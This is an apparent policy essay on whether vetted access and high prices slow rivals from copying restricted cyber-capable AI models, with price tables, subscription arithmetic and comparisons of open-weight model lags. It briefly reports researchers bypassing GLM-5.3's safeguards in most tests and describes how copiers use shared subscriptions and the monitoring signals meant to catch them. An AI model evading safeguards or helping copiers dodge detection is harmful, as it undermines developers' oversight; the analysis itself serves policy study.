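A high price can keep people from using a model even if the seller doesn't vet customers. In April 2026 Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and sold it only to approved organisations. The Pro version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, cost more that month, at $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, according to Hassann's *GPT-5.5 Pricing* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI charged $150 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1-pro, according to *OpenAI API Pricing*.

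The table gives list prices for some of the most expensive models of 2026, and what a copier would pay at each price for the 6.4 billion output tokens in the earlier example. Some of the prices come from secondary sources: ScriptByAI for GPT-5.2 Pro, Hassann for GPT-5.5 Pro, Apidog for Fable 5 and CloudZero for Mythos 5.2. The prices for GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra come from a price list OpenAI had online in late September.

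| Date (2026) | Model | Buyers | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 6.4 billion output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the year | GPT-5.2 Pro | General sale | $21 | $168 | $1,075,000 |
| April | GPT-5.5, Pro version | General sale | $30 | $180 | $1,152,000 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Approved customers | $25 | $125 | $800,000 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | General sale | $10 | $50 | $320,000 |
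| September | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved customers | $12.50 | $75 | $480,000 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | General sale | $10 | $50 | $320,000 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | General sale | $8 | $40 | $256,000 |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved customers | $8 | $40 | $256,000 |

Anthropic charges approved customers nothing extra per token for Mythos 5.2's looser safeguards. OpenAI charged its approved customers nearly four times as much for output from GPT-5.6-Cyber as for output from GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model of the same generation, though Sol was on a promotional price at the time.

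### What only the top plans include

Most consumers and small businesses pay for a monthly plan instead of buying tokens. These were the top individual plans at the end of November 2026:

| Company | Plan | Monthly price | What cheaper plans lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Pro 500 | $500 | A faster mode, Ultrafast, for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol; the largest allowance |
| Anthropic | Ultra | $200 | Ten times the weekly allowance of the Pro plan; no five-hour limit for verified accounts |
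| Google | AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | The Gemini 4 Carbon model; Project Genie, which generates interactive worlds |

Of the three, only Google reserves a whole model for its top plan. Subscribers who pay $19.99 get Gemini 4 Argon, but Google lists Carbon only under AI Ultra. Carbon is also the Google model that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares with the company's own best public model.

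OpenAI's $500-a-month plan mainly offers speed. Ultrafast lets Astra produce up to 300 tokens per second, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI wants $500 a month for ChatGPT now*, but it uses up the plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The $100 plan matters more for the quality of answers, because it is the cheapest plan that gives individual subscribers GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra, in ordinary chat. Plus subscribers pay less but can use Astra only in OpenAI's tools for office work and programming, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

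Anthropic has a similar cutoff at $100, the price of its Max plan. Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable, but Pro subscribers have to buy extra credits for it and free users can't use it at all, according to Anthropic's comparison of plans.

Occasional use of a strong model is still cheap. Through the API, a dollar buys 25,000 output tokens from Fable 5.2, or nearly 19,000 words, and the prompts add a little to the cost. Having such a model work all day, as programmers increasingly do, is expensive.

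### What a copier pays at list price

The 6.4 billion tokens cost $800,000 at Mythos Preview's price and $256,000 at Fable 5.2's. OpenAI offers Astra at half price in some processing modes, which would lower its cost to $160,000. Prompts add very little if each is a single hard question. At 500 tokens each, 800,000 questions total 400 million input tokens, which cost $3,200 on Fable 5.2.

Copying a coding agent takes far more input, because the software resends the earlier steps with every request. Suppose a copier collects 10,000 coding trajectories in 300,000 requests, each carrying 40,000 tokens of earlier text. That makes 12 billion input tokens, which would cost $96,000 at $8 per million. But Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million for text it has recently processed and cached. A copier whose requests consisted almost entirely of cached text would pay closer to $2,400.

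At Fable 5.2's price, the bill is under 5% of the $5.6 million DeepSeek spent on training, and at Mythos Preview's price it is about 14%. The bill is an even smaller share of the model's full cost, because the $5.6 million covered only the final training run. That figure also dates from 2024, and DeepSeek's newer models may have cost more to train.

A large company could still afford a much larger campaign. If the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged 1,000 output tokens each, the output would cost about $6 million at Fable 5.2's price, which is very little for Alibaba, though a lot for a start-up.

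A developer would have to charge $875 per million tokens, about 22 times the price of Fable 5.2, for 6.4 billion tokens to cost as much as DeepSeek's final training run. A security firm that uses 50 million output tokens a year would then pay $43,750 instead of $2,000. Honest customers would also pay the higher price every time they use the model, whereas a copier would pay once for the replies and could train on them as often as it likes.

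Small projects are cheaper still. A project the size of *s1* needs a thousand traces. At 8,000 tokens each, these would cost $1,000 from Mythos Preview and $320 from Fable 5.2. No plausible price would deter a university group from buying that many.

The list of copied models published by the NSA, CISA and FBI gives some direct evidence that companies copy expensive models too. According to the list, both Moonshot and StepFun copied GPT-5 Pro, which is from the same premium line as the two most expensive models in the table. But the agencies don't break down the number of tokens by model, so the companies may have used GPT-5 Pro sparingly because of its price and relied on cheaper models for bulk work.

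Price was hardly a barrier for the first Mythos Preview customers, because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover their work during the preview. Split equally among about fifty organisations, that would be $2 million each, enough for 16 billion output tokens, or two and a half times the amount in the example. The only barriers to those organisations collecting a large training set were the vetting and whatever monitoring Anthropic did.

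### Why copiers buy subscriptions

A flat-rate plan can be far cheaper per token than the API because the developer sets the price with all its subscribers in mind. Suppose 100 people each pay $200 a month. If 90 of them use computing power that costs the developer $50 each and the other ten use $1,000 worth each, the developer takes in $20,000 and spends $14,500, because the light users' fees cover the loss on the heavy users. A copier who runs every account at its limit is a heavy user on all of them, and a developer with only such customers would lose money quickly.

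Developers also accept losses on some plans to win customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran long coding tasks on every paid OpenAI and Anthropic plan until it reached the weekly cap, then calculated the tokens' cost at API prices, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*. The firm found in June that a $200 Claude plan could consume $8,000 worth of tokens. In the firm's follow-up, *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) call the plans heavily subsidised but think they can still make sense as marketing.

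If each plan provides $8,000 of use, the $256,000 worth of Fable 5.2 output would take 32 monthly subscriptions. Because subscribers can use only half their weekly allowance on Fable, a better estimate is 64 subscriptions, or about 21 accounts kept for three months. They would cost $12,800, a twentieth of the API price. This estimate is rough because the allowances and API prices have changed since June, and SemiAnalysis ran coding tasks, which use a different mix of input and output. Even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be a quarter of the API price.

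Savings of this size explain the bulk purchases of shared subscriptions described in the agencies' advisory. The agencies recommend that American companies monitor the ratio of subscriptions to usage, new accounts that go straight to their maximum, and individual accounts with as much throughput as a whole enterprise. Each of the 21 accounts in the example would have to collect about 420 long traces a day, so a careless copier could well trigger the check on new accounts.

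OpenAI prohibits Pro subscribers from sharing login details, reselling access or automatically extracting data. Anyone caught doing so may lose the account. Someone trying to copy the model would then lose one month's fee and have to open another account.

### What usage limits have done

Anthropic used to limit Claude subscribers' usage only within each five-hour period. One person working during the day uses perhaps two of these periods, but several people sharing a subscription in shifts, or a program running nonstop, can use nearly five a day. According to Futurism's *Claude Code Red*, Anthropic said one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

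On 28 August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits. Tech.co's *New Rate Limit Introduced For Anthropic’s Claude* describes them as aimed at people who run the coding tool around the clock and people who share accounts or resell access. A weekly limit removes most of the advantage of sharing an account in shifts, because a second heavy user gets nothing once the first has used up the allowance. Light users can still save money by sharing, since each would otherwise pay for an allowance they don't need.

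凤凰网's *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts on 2 November 2026. Verification is automatic and draws on information such as account history and payments, and new accounts have to wait for it. This check is much weaker than the cyber programme's passport and selfie check, but it slows down someone who opens a batch of new accounts. The weekly allowance stays the same, so a copier with a verified account can collect the week's tokens sooner but can't get more of them.

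Competition makes it hard to tighten limits much further. OpenAI announced at the end of September that it would halve the allowance for work and coding on its $200 plan, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT now has a $500 monthly plan with 8x faster computing*. By the end of November it had cancelled the cut and doubled the allowance of subscribers on the lower one. Megalaa and colleagues write that Anthropic has also repeatedly withdrawn planned cuts to avoid public anger. The heaviest honest users notice lower limits first, and they are the customers both companies are trying to win.

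Weekly caps do make identity checks more useful, because a copier that can't collect everything through one account has to open 20 or 100.

### The same prices for ordinary users

In a poor country, the top plans can cost more than an individual's salary. The monthly incomes in the table are round numbers chosen for illustration, not the medians of particular countries. The table includes Google's two cheaper paid plans for comparison and assumes that the company serves the customer's country.

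| Monthly price | Share of a $4,000 income | Share of a $1,000 income | Share of a $250 income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4.99 (Google AI Plus) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| $19.99 (Google AI Pro) | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| $100 | 2.5% | 10% | 40% |
| $200 | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| $500 | 12.5% | 50% | 200% |

A programmer earning $4,000 a month might well decide that a $200 monthly plan pays for itself. Someone doing the same work for $250 a month would have to spend four-fifths of their income on it. Anthropic offers no standing discounts on individual plans, according to its page *What is the Max plan?*, although eligible non-profit organisations can get them on its Team and Enterprise plans.

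Cheaper plans help with everyday use but generally leave out the strongest models. Google gives free users a small model, Flash-Lite, and subscribers on the $4.99 plan the somewhat larger Flash. OpenAI said early in 2026 that it would test advertising in the United States on its free tier and cheap Go plan to help keep them affordable. Advertising can pay for an occasional short answer, but it is unlikely to cover the cost of an agent running on Astra for several hours.

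Price is therefore a poor substitute for vetting. A company that wants 6.4 billion tokens for training can recover the cost by selling the model it trains. A volunteer who maintains open-source software in Nairobi has no such income to cover a $200 plan, but may have a better claim to a model that finds security flaws.

### Scarce computing power and falling prices

Developers can reply that high prices and tight limits reflect a shortage of computing power, and that both ease within months. There is good evidence that this is true of limits. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* quotes an Anthropic engineer who wrote that the company tightened its five-hour limits at peak times "to manage growing demand". Anthropic later removed that restriction from Claude Code for individual subscribers and doubled the tool's five-hour limits on paid plans. Its announcement,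 *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, attributes both changes to new computing capacity, including the SpaceX deal.

Prices have fallen quickly too. Fable 5 went on general sale two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, at a per-token price 60% lower than Mythos Preview's, and the price fell by another fifth with Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI charges half as much for GPT-6 Sol and Luna as for the previous versions, and the head of its core products said it would keep lowering API prices as models become cheaper to run, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is returning with a change*. Thurrott's *Google I/O* reported that in May 2026 Google cut the price of its top plan from $250 to $200 a month and added a $100 version.

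But prices don't always fall. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, Hassann notes, and OpenAI's most expensive individual plan rose from $200 in late 2024 to $500 in September 2026. Someone who can spend only $20 a month may get today's best model fairly soon, but by then the companies will probably be selling a better one at the higher price.

OpenAI expects the gap between subscription and API prices to narrow, which would make shared subscriptions less attractive to copiers. But if the gap narrows because API prices fall, copying would cost less through either the API or a shared subscription.

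The price per token can also be misleading. In independent tests, Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting cost roughly twice as much per task as Fable 5.1, according to CloudZero. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token, so it must have used about two and a half times as many tokens per task, if the mix of input and output was similar. A customer on a fixed budget who always chooses that setting will finish about half as many tasks with Fable 5.2 as with Fable 5.1.

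## Whether rivals caught up more slowly with restricted models

If restricted access slows copying, rivals should take longer to match restricted models than public ones. Open-weight models make the best comparison, because anyone can test them and many of the strongest come from companies that the US government accuses of copying. Only one case comes close to a fair test. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and sold nothing comparable for two months. An open-weight model matched it on an important hacking test after about four months, which is about as long as an earlier public model had kept its lead in hacking.

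### How far open-weight models usually trail

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it estimated that the average lag since January was four months, or 8 points.

The difference between three months and four is too small to mean much. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an estimate of the lag depends on which closed model one picks, because developers release models in steps and two models rarely have exactly the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had come within two points of it more than eight months earlier. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's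 range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, includes its central score for GPT-5.5, which was released the same week.

Open-weight models have trailed further in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), matched new open models with older closed ones that performed about as well. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

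AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were all on general sale. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the bigger jumps in April from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Other estimates of the lag vary with the tester and the skill. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months in hacking, based on 291 tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on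 cyber* gives the most recent figure for hacking, which is for GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai launched in August.

| Source and date | Skill | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | About 5.7 months |
| CAISI, tests in April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
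| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Vetting has mostly restricted access to hacking skills, so if it slowed rivals, open models should have fallen further behind in hacking than in other areas. In 2025 they trailed by about three months overall and six to ten months in hacking. By October 2026 they trailed by six to seven months in hacking, while the latest overall figure was four months. The extra lag in hacking seems to have shrunk since restriction began. This evidence is weak because AISI and Epoch use different tests, but it does not suggest that vetting opened a new gap.

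### Matching one model at a time

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, comes closest to measuring the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. It gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and records how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests Mythos Preview built a complete exploit in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50. A difference of six could easily be due to chance.

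The Intelligence Index, a common measure of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis, combines many benchmarks into one score. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used it to match GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, and recorded a score of 60 for Claude Fable 5 in June. GLM-5.3 also scored 60 in August, level with Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis. The evaluator Arena runs a narrower test of front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on that test.

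| Closed model | Access (2026) | Test | First open-weight model known to have a comparable score | Time between launches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Public from 5 February | AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, 16 June | 131 days |
| GPT-5.4 | Public from 5 March | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2, 16 June | 103 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Approved customers from 7 April | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3, 14 August | 129 days |
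| Claude Fable 5 | Public from 9 June, with a suspension that month | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, 16 July | 37 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved customers from 9 June | CyberGym | GLM-5.3, 14 August (Z.ai's figures) | 66 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved customers from 9 June | ExploitBench score | None; GLM-5.3 came closest | Not yet matched |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers from 26 June, public from 9 July | Arena's front-end coding test | Kimi K3, 16 July | 20 days, or 7 from public release |

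The table's counts start on the day each developer first offered its model. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and GLM-5.3's weights were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, by early September.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are the most useful pair to compare because in both cases Z.ai was the rival that caught up, and the capability was hacking. Z.ai took 131 days to match Opus 4.6, which was public, and 129 days to match Mythos Preview, which was restricted. If vetting had delayed Z.ai by many months, matching Mythos Preview should have taken much longer. However, Z.ai might have matched it even sooner with its outputs to train on, and the two models were compared on different tests.

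Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test a week after Sol went on general sale. Moonshot couldn't have trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on Sol's answers in that time, so a rival can catch up quickly without copying. Kimi K3's tie with Fable 5 is doubtful. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Artificial Analysis placed Kimi K3 behind both Fable 5 and Sol, so the equal scores may be due to rounding or a change in the index.

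The choice of test makes the biggest difference for Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Z.ai figures reported in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test of developing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Nobody had independently verified these figures when Z.ai published them. If they're right, an open model took about two months to match Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was still far behind at turning them into attacks.

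### Why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking

Kimi K3 was close to Fable 5 in general ability but far behind the American models in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

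The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain this weakness. The US government says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5, whose classifier blocks requests for exploits. That data would therefore include a lot of programming but very little hacking. On this account, the safeguards protected the hacking skills, but Moonshot could still copy most of Fable's general ability. Because Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, vetting Mythos 5's customers can protect only the abilities that Fable's safeguards block.

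There are simpler explanations too. Moonshot may have put little effort into training for hacking, and open models were already further behind in hacking than in general ability in 2025. A month after Kimi K3, Z.ai showed how quickly a Chinese developer could improve if it made the effort. It said it had built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it further on longer and more varied tasks. GLM-5.2 had scored 24% on ExploitBench in the government test, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for its successor two months later. The two figures come from different testers, but Anthropic also found a clear improvement. On 100 of Anthropic's own tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of cases, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

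### GLM-5.3 and the 6-to-12-month forecast

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It added that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

Less than four months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived". They used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. In a test Kumari describes, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, at a cost of $20.40. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it had an interest in stressing the danger of an unguarded rival, but it also had to admit that a free model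 had nearly caught up with one it had restricted.

According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI's own evaluation of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This supports part of Anthropic's claim, though the model could still be less capable than Mythos Preview.

On Epoch's broader index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but probably not on hacking tests overall. If "many other AI companies" means more than OpenAI and Z.ai, Anthropic's forecast was still unresolved in early December.

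If open-weight models take a year to match Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, that won't show that vetting slowed them, because the model's lead and their usual lag could account for the delay. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Closed models on the old trend would have reached its level in about November 2026. If open-weight models trailed that trend by AISI's four to seven months, they would get there between March and June 2027, even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone.

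As far as outsiders know, Z.ai didn't train GLM-5.3 on Mythos outputs. The US agencies say it was trained on outputs from models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both public, and Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills. If these accounts are right, restricting Mythos Preview kept its outputs from Z.ai, but Z.ai still nearly matched it on ExploitBench by using weaker or more readily available models.

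### What else could explain the timing

Other American developers reached similar levels by themselves. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't have produced GPT-5.5 by copying that model. AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. The public version of GPT-5.5 refused many hacking requests, but it gave developers who copy other models a strong new source of reasoning and code while Mythos Preview was still restricted.

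Mythos 5 also had a close rival, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 76.5% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78%, according to Z.ai figures reported in Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Sol did slightly better than Mythos 5 on AISI's network attack test. When several developers have models of about the same strength, restricting one of them hinders a copier less, unless all the developers restrict the same skills.

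Chinese companies also have their own researchers and computing power. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's hacking skills to more post-training, including reinforcement learning. That doesn't rule out copying, because post-training is the stage at which a company would use copied answers. Another Chinese company, 360, claimed in June to have equalled Mythos by combining AI models with its own security data and automated tools. Nobody has verified that claim, but a company can improve at finding flaws without a better model.

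Conditions also changed during the comparison. Anthropic reported that extraction of its models' reasoning had fallen sharply by October, and in November the US government limited Chinese companies' use of overseas computing power. If the next Chinese models are late, it will be hard to tell whether vetting, technical safeguards or a shortage of chips delayed them.

With so few cases, only a very large effect would be visible. Estimates of how long rivals ordinarily take to catch up range from three to ten months, depending on who measures it, when and how. A restriction that delayed rivals by one or two months would be indistinguishable from that variation.

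### How much copying contributes

Vetting can delay rivals by no more than the time they save by copying. If copying American models puts Chinese developers two months ahead of where they would otherwise be, even perfect vetting by every American company would add only about two months to their lag. Restricting just one of several models would add less.

Sokhansanj (2026) doubts that the saving is large in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. His main evidence is that DeepSeek's models were among the strongest in China, even though it had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax in Anthropic's February totals. He thinks DeepSeek may have done little more distillation than other AI companies do, and quotes Elon Musk's testimony that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

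But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company learned, and Anthropic can't see what DeepSeek took from other developers. In September, after Sokhansanj's article, Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to DeepSeek than it had before, so DeepSeek no longer appears to copy very little.

The later totals support him in another way, though. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba had about eight times as many exchanges a day with Claude as Z.ai did, but Z.ai released the strongest open-weight model for hacking. If the amount copied largely determined the result, Alibaba should have been well ahead. Z.ai may have asked Claude better questions or copied from a more useful model than Claude.

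American officials take the opposite view, and have called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and the main reason the gap has narrowed. They don't object to every kind of distillation, and Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. The government hasn't published an estimate of how far behind the Chinese companies would be without distillation.

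In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He calls the model "somewhat distilled" and guesses that it is about six months behind the best closed models, with a smaller gap in post-training and a larger one in pre-training. That would fit with copied answers having helped, since they are mostly useful in post-training. He also thinks Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical work. If so, the scores make Moonshot look closer than it is.

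Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI investigate whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, and whether open-weight models can already provide the same help. CAISI could start with the public weights of GLM-5.2. It could train one copy on answers from American models and another with the same computing power but without those answers, then compare the two on ExploitBench. The test would cover only one model and one method, but it would directly measure an effect that both sides are now guessing at. Until someone runs such a test, Sokhansanj would have the government concentrate on fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which are a problem whether copying saves a rival two weeks or a year.

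### When Chinese developers hold models back

The comparison with open-weight models works only while Chinese companies keep releasing the weights of their best models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai also said it would limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Alibaba already sells some of its stronger models, including Qwen3-Max, only through an API. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a policy on withholding its strongest models.

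If DeepSeek withholds a model that it would once have published, the measured lag of open-weight models may grow even though DeepSeek's research hasn't slowed. It would be a mistake to credit the longer lag to American vetting. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to compare American models with the best Chinese models of any kind, including those available only through an API, but they can't test a model that DeepSeek keeps to itself.

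Other developers would also lose a source of training data. Several public training sets came from DeepSeek's R1, and anyone could use its weights to generate as many answers as they could pay to compute. With fewer models like R1, smaller laboratories would have more reason to copy American ones.

Open substitutes would then depend more on companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Z.ai has a commercial reason to keep releasing open models, because it promoted GLM-5.3 as an alternative to Mythos for open-source developers and small security teams that closed-model companies might not serve. But it has shown that it will delay a release when a model becomes good enough at hacking, and its next model will probably be better at it.

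## Who is left out

Small security teams and open-source developers, the customers Z.ai was courting, had few ways to get Anthropic's Mythos models until October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now both take applications for their cyber programmes, but membership is still small. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz reports that OpenAI gives the number of security professionals in its programme, Daybreak, only as "thousands". In June, Anthropic guessed that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such models. If both figures are roughly right, Daybreak reaches at most about one in twenty of them.

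Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of those without access applied and were rejected, gave up partway through or never applied. The evidence on exclusion therefore comes mostly from eligibility rules, along with public complaints from a few people and governments.

### The EU's five months of talks

Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) mentions only one early Mythos partner outside the United States, the UK's AI Security Institute. By 7 May, the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was publicly demanding guarantees about the model's risks, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). European regulators, banks and security specialists still lacked full access, so they couldn't judge the threat for themselves. Regnier said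 access wasn't the issue, because the EU had laws for dealing with such risks. But until August, the EU's AI Office couldn't use its new powers to demand access to a model.

Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos in late May. A June Financial Times report that ENISA already had access seems to have been premature. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access. According to Info.sk, the unsettled points included what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. Bloomberg adds that Lutnick's June order complicated the talks, and that foreign access to Mythos stayed uncertain even after the White House eased the restrictions.

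On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic launched it and five months after Mythos Preview. ENISA didn't get Mythos 5.1, which was already out. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the British institute hadn't received 5.1 either, even though it had been among the first foreign organisations to test the original. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which had come out that month, so OpenAI seems to have given it access sooner.

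The delay may have done little harm. European banks and power companies run software from Microsoft, Cisco and other early partners, and they benefited when those partners fixed it. CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* said in June that fears that attackers would use Mythos "now seem overstated". But the early partners had no reason to check software that European companies had written for European tax offices or water utilities. Anthropic's expansion to more than 15 countries on 2 June closed some of this gap, though Lutnick's order followed ten days later.

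Foreign organisations are in a better position now. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to some vetted American organisations until it reorganised its verification programme in October, according to a Korean forum post, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Anthropic invited interested customers to apply for the model in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) lists businesses, non-profits, universities and government organisations among the eligible groups, and the list doesn't require them to be American. A German hospital should therefore be able to apply, though Anthropic can still refuse applicants because of the legal environment they operate in.

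American organisations keep some advantages. The US government takes part in every review for the highest tier, so a Polish company that tests power grids must satisfy officials in Washington as well as Anthropic. Members of Project Glasswing moved into that tier without a new review, but only for the models they already used, which suggests that a foreign member with Mythos 5 might have to request access again for a later version. By 1 December, verified US public-sector teams could also use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for American government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

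### Foreign nationals in the United States

Lutnick's June order barred foreigners in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The published rules of the cyber programmes contain no such ban.

Identity checks could, however, let Anthropic spare Americans from a future ban, which it couldn't do in June. Individuals who apply to its programme now show a government document, so if the Commerce Department repeated its order, Anthropic could probably cut off only the foreigners among them. That would be better for the Americans, but fewer people would then have a reason to press the government to withdraw the order. Anthropic would need more information to do this for organisations, because it checks only the applicant's identity document, not every employee's.

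Some foreigners also face an older barrier, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which generally keep American military technology from foreigners who aren't permanent residents unless the government authorises an exception. GovCloud is the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on material covered by ITAR, unwire.hk reports. An engineer on a work visa usually can't see that material, whatever Anthropic decides.

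### Small firms and their larger competitors

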